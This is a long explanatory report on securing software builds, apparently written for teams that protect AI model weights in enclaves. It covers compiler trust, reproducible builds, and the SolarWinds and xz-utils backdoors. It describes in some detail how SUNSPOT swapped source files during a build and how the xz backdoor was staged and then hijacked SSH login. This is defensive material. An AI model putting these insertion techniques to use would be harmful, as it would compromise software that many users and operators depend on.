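Few people have adopted the method. The only real-world use Wheeler describes, apart from his own, is on GNU Mes, a small C compiler that helps build whole operating systems from source. Its developers compiled Mes on three Linux distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, with a different major version of GCC on each. They got the same Mes binary every time, and later did so with tcc as well. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because the three versions of GCC share most of their history and the distributions share components such as the Linux kernel and the standard C library.

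Two student theses extended the demonstrations. At the University of Oslo in 2018, Yrjan Skrimstad put a trusting-trust attack in the Go compiler and detected it by using three compilers instead of two. At KTH in Stockholm in 2023, Niklas Rosencrantz applied the attack and the defence to a hypothetical theft of bitcoin. In both cases the tester knew there was an attack to find. No published case is known in which the test exposed a real attacker's compiler, so it is hard to say whether such attacks are rare or too few people are looking for them.

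Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026), which Wheeler's page mentions, could make independent compilers easier to find. POSIX shell is the standard command language of Unix systems, and several separately written programs can run it. Someone starting from shell scripts could therefore repeat the build with a different shell program each time.

### Certified compilation

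Another approach is to prove that the compiler translates correctly. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy, comes with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source specifies. But other tools produce the CompCert binary, and Silva and Pereira point out that the guarantees no longer hold if those tools maliciously alter it. The proof covers the compiler's source code but not its binary, which leaves the gap that Thompson exploited.

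Silva and Pereira find related limits in two other techniques. Translation validation checks each compilation separately instead of the whole compiler, but when a check fails, the fault may be in the checker. Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that it obeys a specific rule, such as never reading past the end of a list, but code can obey the rule and still be malicious.

Their own proposal, a compiler called Charon, gives each program a number that anyone can calculate from either the source or the compiled code. It assigns a prime number to each position in the program and an exponent to each kind of element, and then multiplies the results. They illustrate the principle with the expression a + b. If a has the code 4, the plus sign 3 and b 7, the number is

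2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000.

Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so adding, removing or moving an element changes the number. If the number from the source equals the number from the compiled code, the compiler has added nothing.

This works only because Charon translates each element of the source into a fixed pattern of instructions. Production compilers rearrange instructions to make programs faster, which would break the correspondence. Charon handles a restricted form of C, without arithmetic on memory addresses, and the largest of its 20 test programs had only 145 elements. Silva and Pereira leave its resistance to deliberate attacks for future work. Somebody still has to run a program that calculates the numbers, and an attacker could tamper with that program, although Silva and Pereira say that the method needs no trusted verifier. The calculation is simple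 enough for several people to write their own versions, which helps.

In 2026, certified compilation is more useful as a supplement to Wheeler's test than as a substitute for it. Silva and Pereira suggest using their compiler in the test. Wheeler argued that a small compiler with a formal proof would be an ideal independent compiler, even if it was too limited for everyday use. Charon could not compile GCC for the test, because GCC's source uses far more of the language than Charon accepts.

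### What a team building enclave images would run

The test applies to the compiler that builds the loader. Developers cannot simply compile the loader with two compilers and compare the results, since those would differ anyway. For a loader written in C, they would need to do the following:

1. Obtain the source of the exact compiler on the build machine, and of its parent if that was a different version. Record every option, library and folder name in the build, and confirm that they can regenerate the binary.
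2. Set up a separate machine with no network connection, a different operating system and an independent compiler. For GCC, an obvious candidate is Clang, which a different project develops, though people often build Clang with GCC, so the team should check where its copy came from.
3. Compile the source twice, as described above, and compare stage 2 with the compiler on the build machine.
4. Treat the assembler, linker and packaging tools as part of the compiler under test, or rebuild them from source on the separate machine.
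5. Build the loader with the tools that passed, and approve the measurement of that image.
6. Repeat the test before adopting any new version of the compiler.

For a loader written in Python, the team would have to use tools that had passed the test to build the interpreter and the compiled parts of libraries such as PyTorch. Prebuilt copies would contain the output of someone else's compiler.

The team would still have to decide how far to trust the compiler's source code. GCC has millions of lines, so no AI developer is likely to review it alone. Wheeler proposes that widely trusted organisations could run the test on important compilers and publish the hashes of the source and binary. An AI developer and a cloud company could then both check their compiler against those hashes. They would be relying on the organisation to be honest, but they could ask a second one to repeat the test.

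### GPU tools without public source

Much of the code that handles the decrypted weights runs on GPUs, and outsiders cannot apply the test to all the tools that produce it. NVIDIA's software first translates GPU programs into PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA documents publicly. The open-source compiler Clang can also do this step. Then ptxas turns the PTX into machine code for a particular chip. NVIDIA distributes ptxas only as a binary, and no complete independent replacement exists. The open-source graphics project Mesa has a compiler that produces machine code for NVIDIA chips, but it takes graphics and compute programs in a format other than PTX.

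NVIDIA's driver includes its own PTX translator, also without public source. NVIDIA does not publish the source of the GPU's firmware either, or of cuBLAS and cuDNN, two libraries that perform much of a model's arithmetic. It does publish the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the kernel.

Checking ptxas would not require a second version of it. ptxas runs on an ordinary processor and produces code for GPUs, so it never compiles itself. A self-copying attack would have to reach it through the compiler NVIDIA uses to build it. Anyone with the source could therefore rebuild ptxas with a compiler that had passed Wheeler's test and compare the result with the released binary. NVIDIA could do this, or let an outside auditor do it, but an AI developer that rents or buys the chips cannot. AMD's GPU compiler is open source, so AMD's customers could rebuild it, although they would still have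 to accept AMD's firmware as a binary.

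## SolarWinds and the case for reproducible builds

An attacker who controls a build server can change the source code that the compiler reads without altering the compiler itself. Intruders did this at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps large firms and much of the US government manage their networks. The code in SolarWinds' repository stayed clean while the signed product contained a backdoor. SolarWinds' compiler was unaltered and would have passed Wheeler's test. Building Orion again on another machine and comparing the results could have exposed the attack, if the two builds would otherwise have been identical.

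### How the backdoor got into Orion

The best accounts of the method come from SolarWinds and from CrowdStrike, a security company that helped it investigate. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses the malware of that name that investigators found on a build server. SUNSPOT started whenever the server did, and checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool, MSBuild, was running. If MSBuild was building Orion, SUNSPOT did the following:

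1. It checked the hash of one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, to confirm that this was the version the attackers had prepared for.
2. It set aside a copy of the file and put in its place a version containing a backdoor, which investigators call SUNBURST.
3. It waited while the genuine compiler compiled the altered file with the rest of Orion.
4. It put the original file back and deleted the copy.

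The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failure would have made SolarWinds' developers look for the cause. The hash check kept SUNSPOT from altering a file that the backdoor did not fit, and the inserted code suppressed compiler warnings about itself. Someone who inspected the source folder after the build would have found nothing wrong.

SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack*, from May 2021, confirms that the attackers did not modify the repository. With the company's earlier findings, it gives this timeline:

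- **January 2019 or earlier:** The attackers get into SolarWinds' systems. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, had dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019.
- **October 2019:** They test the method by adding harmless code to an Orion release.
- **20 February 2020:** They compile the version of SUNSPOT that inserts the backdoor.
- **March to June 2020:** SolarWinds releases infected versions of Orion.
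- **June 2020:** The attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' systems.
- **12 December 2020:** SolarWinds learns of the attack.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. The attackers pursued only a small proportion of the rest. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure and based it on a sample of network records, but White House official Anne Neuberger had given a similar count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in February 2021. The United States blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as SecurityWeek reported.

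Code signing did not help because SolarWinds signed the infected software itself. According to Zero Day's *Research Uncovers New Command Servers Used in SolarWinds Campaign*, attackers inserted the backdoor just before an automated system compiled Orion and signed it with an authentic SolarWinds certificate. A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, and both were true of the infected updates. Approving an enclave's measurement has the same weakness, because it also happens after the build.

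SUNSPOT was easier to avoid than Thompson's backdoor, which travels with the compiler to any machine that uses it. SUNSPOT was a separate program on the build server, so SolarWinds could have produced a clean copy of Orion by building it from the repository on an uninfected machine. But a few lines of malicious code would have been hard to find by comparing the two builds, because builds of a large product usually differ in thousands of harmless ways.

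### What makes builds vary

*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) explains that the same source and tools can produce different output because builds also depend on information from the machine they run on, or on chance.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Tools write the current date into programs, manuals and archives | Leave the date out, or give every tool the same agreed date |
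| Folder names | The compiler records where the source was on the build machine | Tell the compiler to record relative paths only |
| File order | The operating system lists files in no fixed order, and the linker joins them in the order it gets them | Sort the list |
| Archive details | An archive stores the name of the user who built it and the time of each file | Set fixed values |
| Randomness and parallel work | Items come out of memory, or tasks finish, in a different order each time | Sort the results, or fix the starting value of any random numbers |
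| Unused memory | Gaps in a data structure hold whatever was there before | Fill them with zeros |
| Embedded signatures | Other builders do not have the private key, so they cannot make the same signature | Keep the signature in a separate file, or compare the files without it |

Timestamps are the most common cause. The Reproducible Builds project, a non-profit effort that popularised the approach, proposed a standard setting for them called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`. Build tools use the date in this setting, usually that of the last change to the source, in place of the current time. Other causes are less obvious. Lamb and Zacchiroli mention PikePDF, a library whose build script found its source files with a standard Python function that returned them in arbitrary order. As a result, the linker put the library together differently on different machines.

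Signatures need separate treatment because nobody but the signer should be able to reproduce them. With a signed application, the rebuilder can strip the signature from the published file and compare the rest. The Linux kernel is harder to handle because its build can generate a temporary key and sign the kernel's modules with it, so even the same person gets a different result each time. Thomas Weißschuh asked the Reproducible Builds mailing list for feedback on a proposed alternative, in which the kernel holds a list of its modules' hashes. An enclave image that includes a kernel could have this problem, but its builders can avoid it by compiling what they need directly into the kernel instead of using modules.

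Early projects, including the Bitcoin software and the Tor browser, controlled variation by building everything inside a standard virtual machine. This standardizes folder names and user names, but it slows builds and does not remove randomness. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to change the tools so that only the source, the dependencies and the toolchain can affect the output. The Go developers did this for their own compiler. They argue on the Go Blog that hardly anyone will check a build if they must first find the right processor, operating system and folder name. Since version 1.21, released in 2023, Go's tools come out the same regardless of the operating system and processor used to build them.

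### How rebuilders compare results

A rebuilder needs to know exactly what the original builder used. The Linux distribution Debian records this in a `.buildinfo` file, which lists the source version, the version of every build dependency and the hashes of the finished packages. The rebuilder installs the same versions, builds the package and compares hashes. If the hashes differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both files layer by layer and shows the differences in readable form.

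*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) describes a rebuilder set up at a Swiss university. Its server checked for new Arch packages every five minutes, passed them to worker machines and published the results on a website. The system ran on a refurbished desktop computer and a small rented server, although a worker needed at least 32 gigabytes of memory to build every package. Drexel and colleagues found no attack, but they did find a packaging mistake that affected 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool that obtains security certificates for websites. They traced another mismatch to the source of a program that updates device firmware.

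The same comparison can protect a loader. Suppose an AI developer's release server builds a loader image, and builders A and B each rebuild it from the same commit, a fixed version of the source. As in Lamb and Zacchiroli's example, the shortened hash 1337 represents the clean result and BAAD the tainted one.

| What the attacker controls | Release server | Builder A | Builder B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
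| Nothing | 1337 | 1337 | 1337 | The developer approves a clean image |
| The release server | BAAD | 1337 | 1337 | Both builders contradict the server |
| The release server and builder A | BAAD | BAAD | 1337 | The tainted image has a majority |
| The compiler that all three use | BAAD | BAAD | BAAD | The developer approves a tainted image |

An attack like the one on SolarWinds falls in the second row. Builder A alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not which machine was at fault. Builder B's result points to the release server, and analysts would then find the extra code with diffoscope.

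Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users could trust the hash that at least half of the builders report. That rule would fail in the third row. An AI developer can be stricter and approve a measurement only if every builder agrees, since the previous loader can stay in service while someone investigates any disagreement. However, a single faulty or malicious builder can then hold up a release.

The builders must also work independently. If builder A copied its source from the release server's folder during a build, it might copy the swapped file and reproduce the backdoor. Builder A should instead get the commit from the repository and check the commit's hash. A builder who knows the expected build hash can report it without building anything, so the builders should submit their build hashes before they see anyone else's.

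### Progress by 2026

Debian has gone furthest among the large distributions, after more than a decade of patching individual packages and tools. Its test system builds each package twice under conditions that differ in more than 30 ways, such as a clock set 18 months ahead for the second build. The share of packages that compiled but whose two builds did not match fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release.

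Progress on this measure has since stalled. Reproducible Builds' *Overview of released suites* lists 2.2% of packages in Debian's 2025 release as unreproducible on ordinary PC processors. For the next release, which Debian expects to publish in 2027, Reproducible Builds counted 1,256 unreproducible packages in late June 2026, or 3.3%, up from 2.0% in October 2025. The reason for the increase is unclear, but a release in preparation changes constantly as new package versions arrive.

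These percentages measure how many packages can be reproduced in a test, not whether the files that users download are genuine. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, checks those files by rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes. As of May 2026, it had matched over 98% of them on every type of processor, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. For packages that do not depend on the processor, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports that 23,371 matched and 414 did not. Any of those 414 could conceal a tampered build, but a timestamp or sorting problem is far more likely.

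That month Debian also began requiring new packages to be reproducible, a change that its *bits from the release team* (2026) calls "a small step in code, but a giant leap in commitment". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if they cannot be reproduced, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Unreproducible packages that were already in the next release can stay.

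Other projects are at different stages:

- **Arch Linux** had 75.8% of its packages reproducible in November 2023, according to Drexel and colleagues.
- **NixOS and openSUSE** are still building the means to check. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in April that researchers had presented a monitoring system for NixOS, called Lila, and that openSUSE's build service had gained a way to verify rebuilds.
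- **Go** has a strong record. Andrew Ayer, an independent developer, has rebuilt more than 2,600 releases of its tools, and every one matched.
- **Python** lags behind, which matters because so much AI software depends on it. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, wrote in August that PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, still had no defined way to do reproducible builds.

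The Python problem looks fixable. In a study for the 2025 ICSE software engineering conference, Benedetti and colleagues tested 4,000 PyPI packages and could reproduce only 12.2%. Small patches to the packaging tools raised the figure to 98%. The remaining packages ran their own code during the build, which better packaging tools cannot make predictable.

A loader's builders would have to go further than any of these projects, because a container can vary between builds even if every package in it is reproducible. For example, container tools record an image's creation time, and installation scripts may write logs.

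### The objection that nobody rebuilds

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher then at Google, argued in 2020 that users don't need reproducible builds. He reasoned that to check a vendor's binary, a user must first build a trusted copy from source. The user can then run that copy, so comparing it with the vendor's binary adds nothing. Users who would rather have a third party do the checking could download the third party's binary instead.

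brl (2020) defended reproducible builds in *Comments on build reproducibility*, pointing out that most people will never build their own software, but a single suspicious user who does can expose tampering for everyone else. This gives vendors a reason to behave and to protect their servers. Neffenger (2022), in *How to talk to skeptics?*, disputed the premise that a home-made build is trustworthy, since an attacker can easily compromise one machine. Matching builds from different machines, networks and countries are much harder to fake.

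Both replies depend on somebody rebuilding the software. Drexel and colleagues found only a few rebuilding services, most of them run by the Reproducible Builds project itself, and no agreed way for users to act on the results. Since then, van Baal-Ilić has announced a tool that lists the reproducibility status of the packages on a Debian user's machine, and a program called repro-threshold connects rebuilders' results to Debian's package installer.

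Ormandy's objection has less force for enclaves. An AI developer runs a small number of loader images and approves each one, so it can require matching rebuilds before it adds a measurement to the key policy, and nobody has to persuade thousands of users to check. Attestation also solves a problem brl raised, that a vendor could give most people a clean binary and a few people a tainted one. If the key policy lists only the rebuilt hash, an enclave running any other binary will not get the key.

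A blog post also called *Reproducible Builds*, by the maintainer of the Rust programming language in openSUSE, argues more broadly against the effort. It reviews 78 supply-chain attacks listed by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body, and finds only three that reproducible builds might have detected. Better protection of signing keys or download sites would also have dealt with those three. In 30 of the attacks, malicious code was put into the source, where rebuilding does not help. The post concludes that the benefit is too small for the "staggering investment of time and resources".

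The figure of three is probably too low, because the post counts SolarWinds among the attacks that rebuilding would have missed. It assumes that every build host would have produced the same compromised binary. But the repository was clean, so a second build would have produced that binary only if the attackers had also infected the machine that ran it. The suggested alternatives would not have helped here. SolarWinds would have signed the infected update even if its signing key had been in the safest hardware available.

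A count of past attacks is also a poor guide to what a particular defender should expect. Attackers who want to mine cryptocurrency on strangers' computers will take the easiest route, which is often a stolen password. AI developers worry most about theft by state agencies, which can be more patient. The SolarWinds attackers spent at least nine months inside the company before testing their method. Still, the 30 source-code attacks in the count are a good reason for an AI developer not to spend its whole security budget on the build.

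### Who rebuilds for a closed AI developer

Linderud (2020), in *You don't need reproducible builds*, thought that Ormandy's criticism was sound for proprietary vendors but weak for open-source software, where anyone can get the source from its developers and compare it with what a distributor ships. Brl went further, writing that supply-chain security "cannot be solved at all" for closed source. Orion was closed source, so SolarWinds' customers could not have rebuilt it even if its build had been reproducible.

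An AI developer has more choice, because the program that needs checking is the loader, not the model. A generic loader reveals little about the models it serves, so the developer could publish its source. A developer unwilling to publish can show the source to the cloud company that hosts the enclave, or to an auditor, under a confidentiality agreement, and each can rebuild the loader on its own machines. The cloud company is an especially useful builder because it has different staff and networks and its own reasons for distrusting the loader. It is also one of the parties the enclave is meant to keep away from the weights, so a matching build from it should add to the developer's own check, not replace it. The developer could also run the build inside an enclave that signs a record of it, as the Cambridge attestable builds prototype does.

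A developer that shares its source with nobody has to use separate teams of its own. SolarWinds now does something similar. In 2021 it said that it built its software in three separate environments with different credentials, so that an attacker would have to break into all of them. SolarWinds' *Setting the new standard in secure software development* describes the later version. The standard environment builds the product. The validation environment receives the same build jobs, but it has no internet connection and few employees can enter it. The third environment scans the product without rebuilding it. The company also made the compiled output of all its products deterministic, because comparing the builds would otherwise be of little use.

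For protecting weights, internal checks of this kind are worth more than Linderud's and brl's remarks suggest. A software customer may fear that the vendor is dishonest, but an AI developer guarding its own weights needs protection only from intruders and individual insiders. Two well-separated teams that get the same hash can establish that no one who controlled only one team's machines changed the image. To make that true, the developer would need to:

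- give the teams different administrators, so that no one person can alter both builds
- set up the build machines from different templates, since malware in a shared template would infect both
- have each team send its hash straight to the people who control the key policy
- make the key service refuse a new measurement until both hashes have arrived and match.

Some risks remain however carefully the developer separates the teams. If an insider gets a malicious change into the shared repository, both teams will build it. Senior administrators may control both environments through a common login system. The teams probably also download the same compiler from the same place. A regulator, or a customer worried about the privacy of its own data, would still have to trust the developer's word that two teams exist and that their hashes matched.

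### What a match establishes

If the build is reproducible and at least one builder is honest, matching hashes show that the loader is the binary an honest builder gets from the given source, tools and dependencies, and that the other builders added nothing to it. But the hashes would also match if the source, tools or dependencies contained a backdoor.

Even the claim that everyone used the same source s needs checking. Google and Oracle both rebuild popular Java packages from source to offer safer copies. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) examined 85 releases of 28 packages in which the rebuilders' source was not equivalent to the original. For three packages, the original and the rebuild had apparently started from different commits. In most of the others, the build had generated some of the source code, and the result varied from one run to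 the next or with the version of a tool. One network library recorded its own commit number to seven characters in the original and ten in Google's rebuild. These differences look harmless, but each would produce a mismatch that somebody has to explain. The generated code also shows that part of a program's source may never have been in the repository where reviewers would read it.

Tampering with something that every builder uses is harder to notice, because their builds still match. In the attack on the compression software xz, the published release archive contained malicious build instructions, and everyone who built from that archive could get the same tainted binary. Components that arrive already compiled, such as NVIDIA's GPU libraries, go into every builder's image unchanged, so builders can't tell from a match how NVIDIA built them. A match also can't rule out a backdoor in a compiler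 that all the builders share.

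## The xz-utils backdoor and its patient maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. In February 2024 one of its two maintainers, known only as Jia Tan, published a version containing a backdoor. Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, Jia Tan didn't need to break in, because the project's founder had handed over the job of publishing releases after Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than a year. The backdoor came with the official source that Linux distributions download and build.

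### How Jia Tan came to publish the releases

Lasse Collin helped design the xz format between 2005 and 2008 and had maintained XZ Utils, unpaid, since 2009. By 2021 little development was going on. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) think the attackers probably chose the project because one person ran it, few people followed it and an important part of Linux depended on it.

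Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The patch added a settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent obstacle to reproducible builds. Cox sees nothing wrong with either patch, even in hindsight. Jia Tan's change to another project, libarchive, that November looks worse because it replaced a function with a less secure one. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) could not determine whether that change was related to the backdoor.

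In the spring of 2022 other people began to pressure Collin. On 22 April someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained about the delay in handling a patch that Jia Tan had submitted three days earlier. On 7 June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that he had not lost interest, that health problems had limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later a second person, Dennis Ens, urged him to hand over either the C or the Java version of the software. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

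Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Przymus and Durieux also noticed accounts that appeared for one purpose and then became inactive, but found no direct link between those accounts.

The handover then went in small steps:

- **December 2022:** Jia Tan starts merging changes directly into the repository.
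- **March 2023:** Jia Tan becomes a contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software for bugs automatically.
- **May 2023:** Distributions begin using release archives that Jia Tan has built and signed.
- **June and July 2023:** An unknown contributor, Hans Jansen, supplies a feature that the backdoor will later need. Jia Tan has OSS-Fuzz switch the feature off in its tests, because the two are supposedly incompatible.
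- **January 2024:** Jia Tan moves the project's website to GitHub and so gains control of it.

In his review of the project's history on the Tukaani website, Collin explains that he built the archive for version 5.4.2 himself and that Jia Tan signed only its repository tag. Cox, however, credits Jia Tan with building that version in March 2023. Jia Tan's first archives, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, were clean.

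Most of Jia Tan's contributions in these years were documentation and translations, which attract less scrutiny than code. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits, all from 2024. They doubt that anyone could have distinguished Jia Tan from an enthusiastic volunteer.

Collin did check some of this work. Before 5.4.5 was announced, he noticed that its archive recorded the wrong file owners and permissions. The obvious explanation was that Jia Tan had run the wrong packaging command, but Jia Tan would not admit it. Collin built his own archive, compared the two, found no other fault and let the release go ahead. The same comparison would have exposed the altered file in 5.6.0, but there is no sign that anyone did one for that release.

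### From a compression library to the login service

The attack exploited the differences between a project's source repository and its release archive. Developers of C programs usually keep their code in a version-controlled repository, where anyone can see each change. For each release, they also package the source files in an archive for others to build. The archive often contains extra files generated by a tool called Autoconf, including a script that adapts the build to the machine, so nobody is surprised when it differs from the repository. Attackers had exploited such differences before. According to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), they put backdoors in the official packages of the file-transfer servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD.

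Jia Tan divided the backdoor between the repository and the archive, so that neither part looked like an attack. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), also by Cox, follows the build through these stages:

1. **The payload.** On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several compressed test files to the repository. Two of them concealed a script and a piece of malicious code that was already compiled. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and a note in the folder had long warned that many had been made by hand and had no source.
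2. **The trigger.** On 24 February Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release archive included an altered copy of a standard build file, `build-to-host.m4`, which was not in the repository.
3. **The conditions.** When someone built from the archive, the altered file extracted the script from the test files and ran it. The script went on only if the build was for Linux on ordinary PC processors, used gcc and the GNU linker, and was producing a Debian or RPM package. RPM is the package format of Fedora and Red Hat.
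4. **The insertion.** If all the conditions held, the script changed the build instructions so that the malicious code became part of liblzma, the library that does the compression.

Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, thought the package condition was probably there to hinder investigators. Someone who downloaded the archive and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library.

The target was OpenSSH, which most administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify its server to notify systemd, which manages a system's services, when it has started. The modified server loads libsystemd, which at that time loaded liblzma. Code from a compression library therefore ran inside the login service, with access to its memory.

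A program that uses shared libraries keeps a table of the addresses of their functions. For safety, the login service fills in this table as it starts and then makes it read-only. Hansen's feature, which Linux programmers call an indirect function, lets a library run code during start-up to choose the fastest version of a function for the processor. The backdoor ran at that moment, while the table was still writable, and redirected the entry for a function that checks signatures during login. After that, anyone with a particular private key could run commands on the server without logging in. Other users could still log in, but it took longer.

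### Half a second

Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on machines running Debian's unstable version were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new liblzma and 0.3 with the old. The backdoor spent the extra half second searching tables of function names. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then found the cause in the project's own archive. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

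By then the attackers had already had to fix the backdoor. The Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat's systems on 4 March. Five days later Jia Tan replaced the two test files and released version 5.6.1. The stated reason for replacing the files was that the originals contained random data and the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

They may also have been short of time. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma at start-up, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Cox thinks the change would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. Jia Tan lobbied a Fedora packager to take the new version of xz, and on 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to update to 5.6.1. Debian did so on 27 March, a day before Freund's warning.

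The infected versions reached Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE, Arch Linux and the package managers Homebrew and pkgsrc, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Most were test versions of the distributions, not the stable ones that companies run on their servers. The backdoor was also inactive on some distributions, such as Arch, which does not modify OpenSSH to use libsystemd. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

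Debian nevertheless stopped building packages and reinstalled its build machines from its stable version. Those machines use xz to unpack source code, so an infected copy could in principle have affected everything they built.

### Who Jia Tan was

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. In *Half a Second*, an online book about the case (last updated in July 2026), Mastronardi (2026) argues that nobody may ever do so.

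Jia Tan was very likely the attacker, rather than an honest maintainer whose account somebody had stolen. Freund thought a stolen account unlikely because the same person had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks. Björn Persson added on a Fedora list that the distribution had accepted Jia Tan's signing key in May 2023. The attacker had signed the archives correctly.

The rest is conjecture. In the XZ Utils list of authors, the project blames Jia Tan "and the team behind him". A team would fit the supporting accounts, though one person could have run them all. Lins and colleagues speculate that an attack this long and complex needed a sophisticated organisation with steady funding. In April 2024 a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that there was no indication yet whether a state, a hacking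 group or a rogue developer was responsible. No public evidence has settled the question since.

Some people looked for clues to Jia Tan's identity in the time zones recorded with each commit. The programmer Alejandro Colomar posted *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024) less than two weeks after the disclosure. He corrected it two days later, because some commits that seemed to show Jia Tan working in an eastern European time zone had apparently kept the dates of Collin's originals. Collin gives other ordinary explanations, such as one person committing a change in the other's name by agreement. Jia Tan could also have set the computer's clock to any time zone.

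### Infected copies still online in 2025

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and closed the repository, which for some days made it harder for outsiders to investigate. It restored Collin's account on 2 April. He then reviewed everything Jia Tan had contributed and released clean versions on 29 May 2024, as Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) records. Collin chose to leave the malicious test files in the repository's history because they are harmless without the trigger.

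Removing the infected packages from every system built with them has proved harder. In August 2025 the security company Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* (2025) that 12 Debian container images on Docker Hub, a public collection of such images, still contained the backdoor. Images that other people had built on top of these brought the total to more than 35. Binarly had checked only a small part of a collection of nearly 12 million repositories and had not looked for infected Fedora or openSUSE images.

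Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images, but they stayed up. The danger is small in practice, since the attacker would have to reach an SSH server running in the container and hold the right key. But a builder who pinned a loader's base image to one of these dated versions to make builds reproducible would have got the same infected files each time.

### Whether reproducible builds would have caught it

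Ordinary rebuilding would have confirmed the infected library as genuine. Lins and colleagues point out that "the build process being reproducible does not help" if the source archive is compromised. XZ Utils was easy to reproduce. Julien Malka, a NixOS developer, rebuilt it from 17 snapshots of NixOS's package collection, dated 2017 to 2023, and got an identical result every time. An attestable build, such as one made with the Cambridge prototype, would also have accurately recorded the infected archive as its source, unless someone had required it to build from the repository.

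Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests another way to use reproducibility. A builder compiles the library from the release archive and again from the repository's copy of the same version, then compares the results. If the extra files in the archive have no effect on the library, the two builds are identical. If the builds differ, someone needs to investigate the cause.

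NixOS had distributed the infected archive, although its packagers usually prefer the copies of the repository that GitHub makes automatically. NixOS builds xz very early because it needs xz to unpack the source of other packages. Building xz from the repository requires Autoconf, which in NixOS depends on xz. The release archive avoids this circular dependency because it includes Autoconf's output. Malka therefore kept the early build from the archive and added a second build, from the repository, that runs once Autoconf is available.

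| Version tested | Build settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clean version of xz | Normal for NixOS | Identical |
| The infected 5.6.1 | Normal for NixOS | Identical |
| The infected 5.6.1 | With a setting that RPM package builds use | Different: 258 KB from the archive, 210 KB from the repository |

The second test undermines the claim in the title of Malka's article. Because NixOS builds neither Debian nor RPM packages, the malicious script stopped and left the library clean. Malka got a mismatch only by switching on a condition that he already knew about. He admits in a footnote that the title is "a little bit catchy" and that NixOS would not have discovered the backdoor this way.

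Debian and Fedora could have discovered the backdoor by comparing the two builds, because it was active in theirs. The comparison is therefore best suited to builders who want to check their own binary. If an archive contains a trigger that doesn't fire in their build, the comparison won't reveal it, but their binary won't contain the backdoor. An enclave team should run both builds with exactly the settings it uses for the real image.

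The method also depends on several conditions:

- **The package must be reproducible from both sources.** In 12 of the 17 snapshots, Malka found one or two packages in NixOS's basic build environment that were not reproducible at all. One of them, until 2021, was gcc.
- **The builder must find the right commit.** Projects move, and developers can change the tags that mark a release, as *No Snake Oil* (2026) warns in a study of Python packages. XZ Utils had a harmless case of this. Jia Tan tagged version 5.4.4 in a separate copy of the code, and Collin had the tag moved, so the change log in the archive names two commits that don't match the repository.
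- **The repository's host must be honest.** An attacker who controlled GitHub could supply a tainted copy. Malka considers this much less likely than a malicious maintainer.
- **The suspect software must not corrupt the check.** Malka's second build runs on a system that the first xz helped to create. He thinks an attack that exploited this would be too complex to be likely. A builder who is less confident could make the second build on a machine with an older xz.

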